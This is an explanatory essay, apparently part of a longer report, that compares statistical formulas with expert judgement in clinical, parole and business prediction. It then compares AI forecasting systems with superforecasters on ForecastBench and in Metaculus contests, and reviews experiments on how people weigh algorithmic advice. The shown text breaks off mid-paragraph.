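A second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. Gottfredson and Moriarty, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions*, cite it as confirmation of the older results. In the most strictly selected studies, statistical methods were on average 13% more accurate than practitioners. This average combines 48 results from very different tasks and does not show how accurate either method was. If the 13% is a proportional gain, practitioners who were right about 60 patients in 100 could have been right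 about 68 by using statistical methods.

Neither meta-analysis found much research on economic or political events, but a few studies have examined business failure. In one from 1976, bank loan officers looked at financial data on 60 firms and picked the 30 they thought would go bankrupt within three years. They were 74% accurate, compared with 82% for a statistical method (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993, *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*).

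The same chapter describes a study of parole decisions in Pennsylvania. Between October 1977 and May 1978, parole interviewers questioned 1,035 prisoners. The board made final decisions in 743 cases and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. About a quarter of those released failed on parole within a year. The interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to who failed. The highest correlation was 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. A model using only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached a correlation of 0.22.

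The model's correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in outcomes, so its predictions were poor too. The study also has a gap that Dawes and colleagues dismiss too quickly. Nobody could observe how the men refused parole would have behaved, and those were the men the interviewers thought most dangerous. If the interviewers were right about them, the comparison left out the interviewers' best predictions. It also left out the model's predictions for the same men, but the model's variables had less influence on who was refused parole. However, the board released 85% of the men, so this gap probably doesn't explain why the interviewers' correlation was as low as 0.06.

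Most of the cases in which Dawes and colleagues found that professionals beat formulas are in medicine, probably because the doctors had extra information. In one intensive care unit, a doctor who had examined the patients predicted their survival better than a standard scoring system did. A later version of the system outperformed such judgements. When both sides had identical data, Dawes and colleagues found no cases in which the professionals did better.

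### Why simple rules do well

A formula always gives the same answer when it receives the same facts, but people don't. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy. Twenty-nine clinicians had read personality test profiles and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each clinician's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. Every equation predicted the true diagnosis better than the clinician it imitated, because it kept the clinician's usual way of weighing the evidence but removed the inconsistency from case to case. The gains were small, but by 1981 researchers had found the same result in 15 studies.

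The weights matter less than one might expect. In 1974, the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed with Bernard Corrigan that equations with randomly chosen weights did about as well as equations fitted to the judges' predictions, as long as each factor counted in the right direction.

A small example shows why. Suppose three unrelated facts about a prisoner, all put on the same scale, help to predict parole violation, and the best possible weights for them are 3, 2 and 1. A score using those weights has a correlation of 0.40 with the outcome. Now someone who doesn't know the weights simply adds up the three facts. The simple sum and the ideal score have a correlation of

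(3 + 2 + 1) ÷ √[(3² + 2² + 1²) × (1² + 1² + 1²)] = 6 ÷ √42 ≈ 0.93

The sum therefore keeps 93% of the ideal score's accuracy, and its correlation with the outcome is 0.37. An experienced officer might know the ideal weights but apply them unevenly. If this adds random variation with half the spread of the ideal score to each judgement, the officer's correlation with the outcome is 0.40 ÷ √(1 + 0.5²), or 0.36.

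| Who predicts | Weights | Random variation | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal formula | 3, 2, 1 | None | 0.40 |
| Simple sum | 1, 1, 1 | None | 0.37 |
| Officer, fairly steady | 3, 2, 1 on average | Half the score's spread | 0.36 |
| Officer, erratic | 3, 2, 1 on average | Equal to the score's spread | 0.28 |

The officer understands the problem better than the person adding up points, but still does slightly worse. If the three facts tend to go together, as past convictions and prison violations do, the simple sum comes even closer to the ideal. Vold's Minnesota parole scores followed much the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.92 between the weighted and unweighted versions.

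The facts have to be on comparable scales. Grove found that sums of raw scores did worse than properly weighted formulas, which makes sense if one test runs to 800 points and a grade average to 4. The University of Oregon's psychology department dealt with this by multiplying applicants' grade averages by 100 before adding their test scores.

Outcomes also depend on events that nobody can know in advance, such as a parolee running into old friends in the first week out of prison. A formula fitted to past cases allows for such luck by making cautious predictions, because luck affected those cases too. A professional who builds a story about one person has to guess at these events or leave them out. Dawes and colleagues add that people are good at explaining an outcome afterwards and easily mistake this for being able to predict it.

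Professionals can still observe useful information even when they combine it poorly. In a 1972 study, pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease on nine features and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had very little relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine separate ratings predicted survival modestly well.

### "We use both"

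Many professionals say they do not have to choose between statistics and experience because they use both. Grove and Meehl reply that the two methods often disagree about a particular person. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school must still either admit or reject the applicant.

This answer works well for decisions but poorly for probabilities, because an official can average two probabilities. Blattberg and Hoch compared business forecasts by managers and models in 1990 and recommended averaging the two with equal weight.

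Professionals who claim to use both methods usually mean that they look at the formula's answer and change it where they see fit. Dawes and colleagues report that in the few settings where researchers had tried this, it did worse than the formula alone. In one experiment, people had to pick baseball's most valuable player for past seasons. They learned that a simple rule, choosing the candidate whose team finished higher, was right 70% of the time. People who knew more about baseball and people who knew less both did worse than the rule, and the more knowledgeable group did worse than the other, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Picking baseball players is very different from deciding parole, and Dawes and colleagues regret that so few settings had been studied.

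### The individual and the broken leg

Grove and Meehl answer another common complaint, that statistics describe groups while the professional has to deal with one unique person. In their example, a patient asks how often people die of a risky operation, and the physician who suggested it replies that statistics are irrelevant because every patient is unique. The patient has good reason to reject that reply, since even someone who will have the operation only once should prefer a 1% risk of death to a 5% risk.

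The harder problem is deciding which group a person belongs to. Meehl, then 75, used his own chance of dying in the coming year as an example. Being a white man of 75 gave one figure, a damaged heart valve raised it, and a daily five-mile walk lowered it. Each figure is correct for its own group, but the groups shrink quickly with each added fact, since ten yes-or-no facts create 1,024 groups. Neither statisticians nor doctors who compare a patient with others from memory have a perfect solution.

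Meehl himself supplied the best argument for overriding a formula. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Then someone learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with 84%. Each kind of fact like this is too rare for anyone to have put it in the equation, but there are many kinds, so together they might affect quite a few cases.

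Both sides accept the broken-leg example, but they disagree about how often a parole officer or psychologist has evidence that decisive. Grove and Meehl point out that a cast is unmistakable and its effect on walking is certain. A caseworker can be mistaken about whether a client has "turned a corner" and about how that would affect the client's behaviour. Grove and Meehl also offer a proof that professionals are usually wrong when they disagree with the formula. The two are equally accurate where they agree, so if professionals were usually right where they disagreed, they would be more accurate overall, and the studies show that they are not.

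The proof is slightly overstated. In the half of the studies that ended in a near tie, the professionals must have been right in roughly half of the disagreements. Grove and Meehl also admit that most disagreements don't involve a "broken leg", meaning a rare but decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Instead, the professional has weighed the usual facts differently or less consistently, and some of these overrides could be good.

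Suppose a caseworker and a formula each predict the outcomes of 1,000 cases. They agree on 800 and are right in 600 of those. They disagree on the other 200. In 30 of these, the caseworker knows a decisive fact and is right 24 times. In the remaining 170 there is no such fact, and the caseworker is right only 60 times.

| Rule for disagreements | Correct predictions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Follow the caseworker | 684 |
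| Follow the formula | 716 |
| Follow the caseworker only where there is a decisive fact | 734 |

An accuracy study of this office would find the formula more accurate, but a manager who therefore banned overrides would get 18 fewer correct predictions than under the best policy. Grove and Meehl recommend letting professionals override the formula, but only with a high threshold. They knew of no study that had tested whether people can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, so the main question about overrides was still open in 1996, after nearly 70 years of research.

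### Defenders of clinical judgement

The American psychologist Robert Holt, the best-known critic of Meehl's conclusion, argued from 1958 onwards that the studies had mostly tested "naive" clinicians, who made unfamiliar predictions from poorly chosen data and had no chance to learn from their mistakes. Holt thought a fair test would let clinicians study what the outcome depends on, gather suitable evidence and check their method on earlier cases, as the statisticians had done.

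The evidence on feedback gives Holt little support. Goldberg gave judges immediate feedback over 861 trials, and they were still much less accurate than an equation with four equally weighted variables. Grove found that experience and years of training made little difference to how well professionals did against formulas. But Holt asked for more than feedback on test profiles, and many studies did set professionals tasks that differed from their normal work. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a statistician's notebook on the dispute, adds that other research finds people judge quite well in conditions they are used to, which the formula studies may not have reproduced. The Pennsylvania parole study partly answers this doubt, because its interviewers were doing their ordinary jobs.

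Later work on violence gave Holt's side better support. Gottfredson and Moriarty cite a 2005 study of offenders by Douglas, Yeoman and Boer, who used a fixed checklist of risk factors called the HCR-20. The assessor works through the list and then makes a personal judgement instead of adding up the points. These judgements predicted violence as well as the statistical scores did. So professionals may be able to keep the final judgement if they follow a set procedure in the steps before it. Some researchers had called for "complete replacement" of existing practice with actuarial methods. Gottfredson and Moriarty reject this, but they accept that statistical prediction is generally more accurate, and they defend the probation officer's role mainly by pointing to rare events and to work other than prediction.

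### Ethics and the changing world

Some clinicians have objected that a formula treats a person like a laboratory rat. Grove and Meehl find this objection offensive. They argue that if a formula is more likely to pick the treatment that works, a clinician who ignores it to preserve a warm relationship puts their own feelings ahead of the patient's good. A doctor can use statistics to choose a drug and still be kind to the patient.

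That works for patients, whose interests the prediction serves, but less well for prisoners. A parole score helps the board protect the public, and a more accurate one may keep a particular man in prison longer. Burgess included nationality in his factors, and a prisoner could reasonably object to that even if it improved the predictions. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, trace the early crime-prediction methods partly to eugenics, the movement that blamed crime on inherited inferiority. Judges and boards of the period may have held the same prejudices, and a printed list of factors at least lets critics see them, but an accuracy study cannot settle which facts a government may fairly hold against someone.

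Critics also said that formulas would go out of date, and the parole tables did so quickly. In the 1930s Barkev Sanders built a table from 5,683 federal prisoners released over one year and tested it on 2,838 released in the following six months. In the second group, violation rates no longer rose steadily with predicted risk. A table that Illinois introduced in 1938 had a milder fault. Men paroled in 1939 and 1940 violated parole less often than it predicted at every score, by an average of about 13%.

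Grove and Meehl are right that changing conditions also mislead professionals, who seldom keep records that would reveal their errors. Lloyd Ohlin, who worked on the Illinois tables, found that adjusting them every year using the latest first-year violations made the predicted rates reasonably accurate again. The adjustment did not make the tables much better at distinguishing higher-risk prisoners from lower-risk ones, and a board without someone like Ohlin on its staff would have been left with the old figures.

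### Why did professionals resist?

After answering 17 objections, Grove and Meehl suggest six causes for the resistance. Very little of what they offer is evidence.

| Suggested cause | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Fear of losing work and income | An imagined office where 2 of 20 social workers would be enough |
| Threat to self-image and status | An analogy with law partners outdone by paralegals |
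| Attachment to theories | A general appeal to the discomfort of conflicting beliefs |
| Belief that formulas dehumanise people | Recorded complaints, for example at Oregon |
| Dislike of machines that rival human minds | People's unease about chess computers |
| Poor scientific education | The authors' impression of American training programmes |

Dawes and colleagues, including Meehl himself, are more candid and write that Meehl had "speculated" about the personal factors. All of these authors were on the same side of the argument. They may be right, but they were explaining why their opponents disagreed without having asked any of them.

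An anecdote gives some support to the fear of losing one's job to a formula. Dewey (2007) retells the story, first published by Cohen and Hannigan in 1978, of a clinic employee who found a way to predict which clients would stay with a programme. The clinic dismissed her once it had the method. However, she had built the formula herself, and the story doesn't show that any clinician refused to use one out of fear.

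There is better evidence that people consider formulas dehumanising than that this opinion stops organisations from using them. Dawes found that Oregon's psychology department could have used test scores and grades to screen out 55% of the applicants its committee rejected, without losing anyone it accepted. He checked this the following year by secretly passing some applicants below the cut-off to his colleagues. None received a rating high enough to have a chance of admission. When the department later published its formula, some people protested that it was dehumanising, but the department still used it.

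Grove and Meehl think poor education is probably the largest cause of resistance to formulas, and say that many practitioners had never heard of the research. A survey could easily test this by asking whether practitioners who know the studies use formulas more, but they cite none. Their account of psychology also counts against a general dislike of machines as the explanation, because clinicians could already buy computer-written interpretations of personality tests. Those interpretations did not have to be based on statistics about outcomes, so a profession that pays for them has accepted computers but may still be avoiding actuarial methods.

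A better-supported explanation for why formulas went unused is that practitioners often had no good one to use. They told advocates of formulas, such as Grove and Meehl, that no equation existed for their own clinic. The advocates replied that practitioners could build one with a clerk and a few hundred cases, which was true, but someone had to decide to do it.

### What happened in psychology and parole

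In psychology, Grove and Meehl wrote in 1996 that most professionals still predicted by judgement, and that "apparently" only a minority favoured actuarial methods. Professionals probably did often work without these methods, since even Grove and Meehl's opponents did not dispute it. But Grove and Meehl gave no figures, so we cannot tell from their account how common this was or whether it was becoming less so.

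Illinois employed "sociologist-actuaries" in its prisons to calculate parole scores from statistical tables. In 1954 it was still the only state that kept such tables up to date and used them in choosing whom to parole. Official doctrine elsewhere favoured discretion. The National Parole Conference of 1939, quoted in Ohlin's *Selection for Parole* (1951), declared that the law should give boards "broad discretion" over release. Schuessler blamed the tables' slow spread on political, legal, economic and ideological conditions, but conceded that they had not greatly reduced the uncertainty about individual prisoners. Boards that declined to copy Illinois in 1954 were therefore giving up a fairly small improvement.

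California and the federal government adopted actuarial instruments in the 1970s, and 26 other states had followed by 2004, according to *History, Race, and Prediction*, a review of Harcourt's work. Greater accuracy is unlikely to explain this spread, because the models of the 1970s typically had correlations of about 0.3 with parole violation, and Pennsylvania's had a correlation of 0.22.

Outside pressure fits the timing better. Carroll and colleagues, who ran the Pennsylvania study, note in *Evaluation Diagnosis and Prediction in Parole Decision Making* (1982) that boards adopted written guidelines that included prediction scores largely in response to critics who called their decisions arbitrary, inconsistent and inaccurate. This is close to what Porter's theory of distrust implies. Parole itself was also in decline in those years, and by the early 2000s twelve states no longer used it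 for new cases. The boards adopted the formulas when their judgement had become hard to defend in public, about half a century after Burgess demonstrated the method.

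## AI forecasters against skilled human forecasters

Wars and elections are rarer than parole violations, and for a long time hardly anyone checked experts' predictions about them. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting testable political and economic predictions from experts and recording which came true. The subject specialists in his *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) did barely better than random guessing, according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Tetlock later found people who did much better, through a tournament funded by US intelligence. Researchers now use these superforecasters, who were among the tournament's most accurate participants, as the standard for measuring AI.

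### From a question to a probability

An AI forecaster is usually a commercial language model inside a "scaffold", a program that leads it through a research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes his trial of an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch. Alexander asked how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three sub-agents (separate model runs that each researched part of the question) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%. Its reasons included the number of viruses that cause colds (more than 200), the cost of refitting buildings with air cleaners, and the lack of a national count of colds. It cited 212 sources, and the forecast cost $8.

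A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three forecasts could be wrong, and nobody can score them until 2040.

Cassi AI's system, one of the most accurate AI forecasters, breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another uses their reasoning to produce the final probability. The instructions to the model can be quite simple. The forecasting website Metaculus instructs its own bots to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario that would lead to each possible answer. Its instructions also include a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo.

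A good scaffold improves a bot's forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. Prize-winning bots used more research sources than the others, and most of them combined several forecasts.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs a continuing test called ForecastBench. *ForecastBench* (2024) describes the test's 1,000 questions, which software generates and regularly updates. All are about future events, so a model cannot have read the answers in training. Expert forecasters beat the best model in 2024. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that a year later models had overtaken the general public, but the best model still trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081 (lower is better).

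In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would put the superforecasters at least this far ahead 41% of the time. The p-values for xAI and DeepMind were about 0.15, which is weaker support for parity. Even a high p-value does not prove parity, because a small real gap could also produce one.

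ForecastBench now reports accuracy on a scale called the Brier Index. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, gives two pairs of values in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, and both fit this formula:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

The index values below are those Harford reported in autumn 2026, and the Brier scores follow approximately from the formula.

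| Forecaster | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 100 | 0 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 | 0.15 |
| Always saying 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

Harford rightly remarks that ordinary people and untuned models are much closer to the dart-throwing chimps than to perfection, but perfection is an unfair standard. If every event had a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who gave exactly that probability each time would still average a Brier score of 0.21, an index of only 54. Nobody knows how much higher than 69 the best possible forecaster could score.

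The comparison's main weakness is that the two sides answered different questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts in mid-2024, and the AI systems have since answered newer questions. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty, but the institute concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and without the teams that usually make them more accurate. The company has an interest in defending its product, but the criticism is fair, because ForecastBench combined the forecasts of people working separately and a government could hire a team. Few governments do so for everyday questions, though, so the superforecasters' hurried forecasts may still be harder for AI to beat than the forecasts most ministries use.

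Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions about series such as share prices, whose history a computer can look up. The other half comes from "market" questions, which the institute takes from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where a price or an average forecast already exists. In April 2026 superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By July Cassi had become the first named system to rank above them.

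A system can score well on market questions by copying the price. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and 26 of 122 were identical. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were given, and that none clearly beat it. The superforecasters and Cassi came closest to doing so. An official who can already look up a market price may gain little from either one. The AI is more useful for the many policy questions that have no market, but it then has no price to use.

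Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. The system's written reasons showed that it had relied heavily on market trackers.

### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus avoids comparing forecasts on different questions by giving bots and professional forecasters the same ones at the same time. Its Spring 2026 FutureEval tournament attracted 173 bots, which answered questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. It formed the opposing team from the ten bots that had done best on the remaining questions, so that no bot would be selected for lucky answers on the 99. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' probabilities.

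The score depends on how much probability each team gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question it is

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score below zero means the professionals did better. The last column of the table below translates each average score into an example where the professionals gave an event an 80% chance and it happened.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
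|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73.2% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67.0% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the Summer result, a lead of 0.26 points for the professionals. The p-value was 0.935, so the lead is no evidence that they were better. There could still be a real difference, because these two figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way, which in the example is the gap between 80% and 75%. The bots' improvement since mid-2025 is much too large for that margin to explain.

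The choice of bots still matters. A team of all 274 bots in the Summer tournament scored −12.08, so an agency cannot match the professionals simply by averaging every available system. Four individual professionals finished above every bot that summer, down from nine in the spring.

In the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions, humans came first and second and Preseen's system came third. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a bot was leading the Summer Cup on 20 August, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these contests to exhibition matches. With so few questions and so many entrants, the winner is probably lucky as well as skilled.

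None of these results shows that AI has overtaken the best human forecasters. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, because much of the error comes from chance and skilled humans are already near the limit of possible accuracy. They would therefore expect a tie. If AI builds a clear lead over the next year or two, their prediction will have been wrong.

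### Conditional and causal forecasts

Most of these questions ask whether something will happen within a few months, but a minister choosing a policy needs conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions in about late 2025, and that the AI did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts at the institute still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and they would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person. This evidence is second-hand, and the institute is preparing a proper benchmark.

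Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a recession has a 30% chance, and the government would introduce a hiring subsidy in 80% of recessions but 20% of other years. The subsidy always lowers the chance of high unemployment, as the first two rows below show.

| | With the subsidy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of high unemployment in a recession | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of high unemployment otherwise | 5% | 10% |
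| Conditional forecast | 33% | 15% |
| Causal forecast | 18.5% | 25% |

The conditional forecasts make the subsidy look harmful because governments mostly use it when a recession has already arrived. Both forecasts would still prove accurate if scored over many years. The minister needs the causal forecast, which puts the chance of a recession at 30% with or without the subsidy.

One remedy is to forecast the outcome for every combination of the relevant facts and compare cases that differ only in the policy. An AI forecaster can work through all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no facts, but someone still has to choose the right ten. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries this, but knows of no study of how well it works.

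The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because no one can observe the outcome of a policy that the government rejects. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it many times to find the true causal effect, then compare that with the AI's forecast. A game is simpler than an economy, so the results will be better evidence of whether AI can distinguish the three kinds of forecast than of its accuracy on real policies.

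### Distant and rare events

ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but most of those with known answers are short-term. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They put its probability at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's movement had put much of its money and energy into such a treaty, and Alexander decided that the question was probably outside what the systems were good at. Alexander admits how this looks, having predicted in the same post that other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasts. But there is no track record on such questions to show whether Alexander was right to dismiss the answers.

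Forecasters have a poor record of predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical puzzles, that year. AI had solved one by November. This miss proves little by itself, but most of the misses have been underestimates. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* cites a February 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark by 2028. The institute announced likely parity five months later. Governments planning for AI should therefore allow for faster progress than these forecasters expect.

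### AIRO, a machine assessment of catastrophic risk

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of AI forecasts about rare and distant disasters. Four leading models each search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with a short rationale. The dashboard reports the median and updates it weekly, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The figures below, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), are for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. The institute had asked a panel of human experts similar questions a few months earlier.

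| Catastrophe | AIRO | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The AI forecasts for 2050 are two to three times as high as the experts', and accuracy scores cannot show which are closer to the truth. The four models' forecasts of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. If none happens, the lowest and highest forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.0002 and 0.0056. That difference is tiny, although a government that believed the higher forecast might spend five times as much on prevention.

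The institute's case for trusting AIRO rests partly on ForecastBench, whose questions are more ordinary than AIRO's and resolve much sooner. This evidence is some reason to take AIRO's forecasts seriously, but it is weak for events with no close precedent. Several of the forecasts are also about products of the companies that make the models. Harford finds the prospect of forecasts from systems that powerful companies control "not wholly reassuring".

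AIRO may be more useful for tracking changes. The models estimate how the risk would change if AI advanced faster than expected over the next six months. In September, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high under this assumption, which would raise it from 0.47% to roughly 0.7%. The institute has also published preliminary forecasts that depend on policy scenarios. A minister would most want this kind of forecast, but AI did poorly on it when the institute last tested it.

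### What carries over from the formula studies

Grove and Meehl's argument for choosing the cheaper method when two perform equally well also applies to AI and human forecasters. According to Alexander, a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, while an AI forecast costs a few dollars and takes minutes. Taking the median of several AI forecasts also removes some inconsistency, as Goldberg's equations did for clinicians' judgements.

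AI forecasters have one advantage over the old formulas, which is that they can pick up unusual facts about a case. A parole table could not take account of a prisoner's broken leg, but an AI forecaster that reads this morning's news may find a rare fact that should change the forecast. It will still miss a confidential cable, so officials have a better case for overriding it when they hold that kind of information than when they have read the same newspapers.

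Other parts of the formula studies do not apply to AI forecasters, because an AI forecaster has no fixed rule. Researchers could test the same parole table for decades, but a developer may replace an AI model before the outcomes it forecast are known.

The formula studies also compared formulas with the professionals who did the job. The ForecastBench and Metaculus results compare AI with superforecasters and professional forecasters, so they don't show how it would do against a ministry's own analysts. Tetlock's 2005 findings suggest that it would easily beat them. More recent evidence is more favorable to specialists. In a tournament that began in 2022, subject experts were about as accurate as superforecasters on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Bright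 Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists experts' political forecasts alongside those of three AI systems, but the experts' forecasts cover only six events.

A ministry that ran its own comparison would have to wait for a reliable result. When the bots trailed by 20 points in mid-2025, Metaculus had 93 questions and a margin of error of nearly nine points. With ten questions a year, the ministry's margin after the first year would be about 26 points, so it could easily miss a 20-point gap. Illinois could test its tables on thousands of parolees, but a foreign ministry may have to rely on contests run by others, with questions it didn't choose.

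## Experiments on how people weigh advice from an algorithm

An AI forecaster as good as the best humans helps a government only if officials act on its forecasts. Office records seldom show what an official would have predicted without help, so researchers have turned to experiments. Some found that people avoid algorithms that predict better than they do, while others found that people follow algorithms more readily than human advisers. These findings are compatible, largely because the experiments compared the algorithm with different alternatives.

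### After people see the algorithm make mistakes

Much of the research on algorithm aversion starts from five studies that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported in *Algorithm Aversion*. In one, 361 people played a university admissions officer. They used test scores, work experience and other facts to predict how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model also predicted the students' performance from the same facts.

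Some participants first made 15 practice predictions and saw how accurate they were. Others saw how accurate the model's predictions were, or saw both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

The model was mediocre but much more accurate than the participants: its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' results, compared with 0.16 for theirs. Yet people who had seen how well the model predicted were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen how well they themselves predicted. Most of the people who saw both had seen the model outperform them, and across the five studies this was true of 610 out of 741.

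Two further studies asked people to rank American states by number of airline passengers, and another asked people to choose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. The table shows how strongly seeing both sets of results was linked to rejecting the model, on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1. The figures are calculated from the test statistics that Dietvorst and colleagues report.

| Task | Extra error of the human predictions | Link, everyone who saw both | Link, only those who saw the model win |
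|---|---|---|---|
| Students, own predictions | 15% | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Students, a stranger's predictions | 15% | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Airline passengers | 97% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Airline passengers, repeated | 90% | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The effect was weaker where the model had a bigger lead. That may mean people forgive errors when an algorithm is clearly better, but the airline studies also differed in other ways. For instance, they took place online, and participants chose a forecaster for one prediction instead of ten. The 0.09 in the third row could easily be due to chance.

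Part of the loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because it did worse than people expected. In the repeated airline study, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6. The same people expected a human to get about 17 exactly right, and humans got 2. Yet seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the larger human mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one.

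When an agency publishes a tool's accuracy to satisfy critics, its staff may become less willing to use the tool, because every such record includes misses, even if the tool's probabilities are perfect. Showing staff that their own record is worse may not change their minds.

### An algorithm or another person

The people in those studies had to choose between a model and a human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, instead measured weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. They gave everyone in an experiment the same advice and changed only its label. The advice was an average of many people's guesses, so the researchers could truthfully describe it either as other people's estimate or as the output of a simple algorithm.

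| Task | Participants | Weight when labelled "algorithm" | Weight when labelled "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast the chart position of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whether one stranger would like another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

People moved further towards the algorithm's advice than towards human advice every time, even in matchmaking. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the matchmaking result, and on average the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

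None of these participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake, which removes much of the conflict with the earlier studies. Dietvorst's participants were also willing to rely on the model, or at least indifferent, before they saw its results.

The rest of the conflict comes partly from people's attachment to their own opinions. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people who had seen no results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. An analyst who prefers their own forecast to a machine's might also prefer it to a colleague's, but in a study without that comparison, this preference will look like aversion to algorithms.

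People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In another experiment, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that averaged the estimates of 314 people. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. Their estimates would have been most accurate with weights of about 0.5 for the person's advice and close to 1 for the algorithm's. Participants gave both kinds of advice too little weight, but the shortfall was larger for the algorithm's.

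### A little control over the output

Officials can often change a tool's forecast before accepting it, which participants in Dietvorst's earlier experiments could not do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether this option makes people more willing to use a model. Participants predicted high school students' rankings on a mathematics test, on a scale of 0 to 100. They could rely entirely on themselves or use a model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 points on average.

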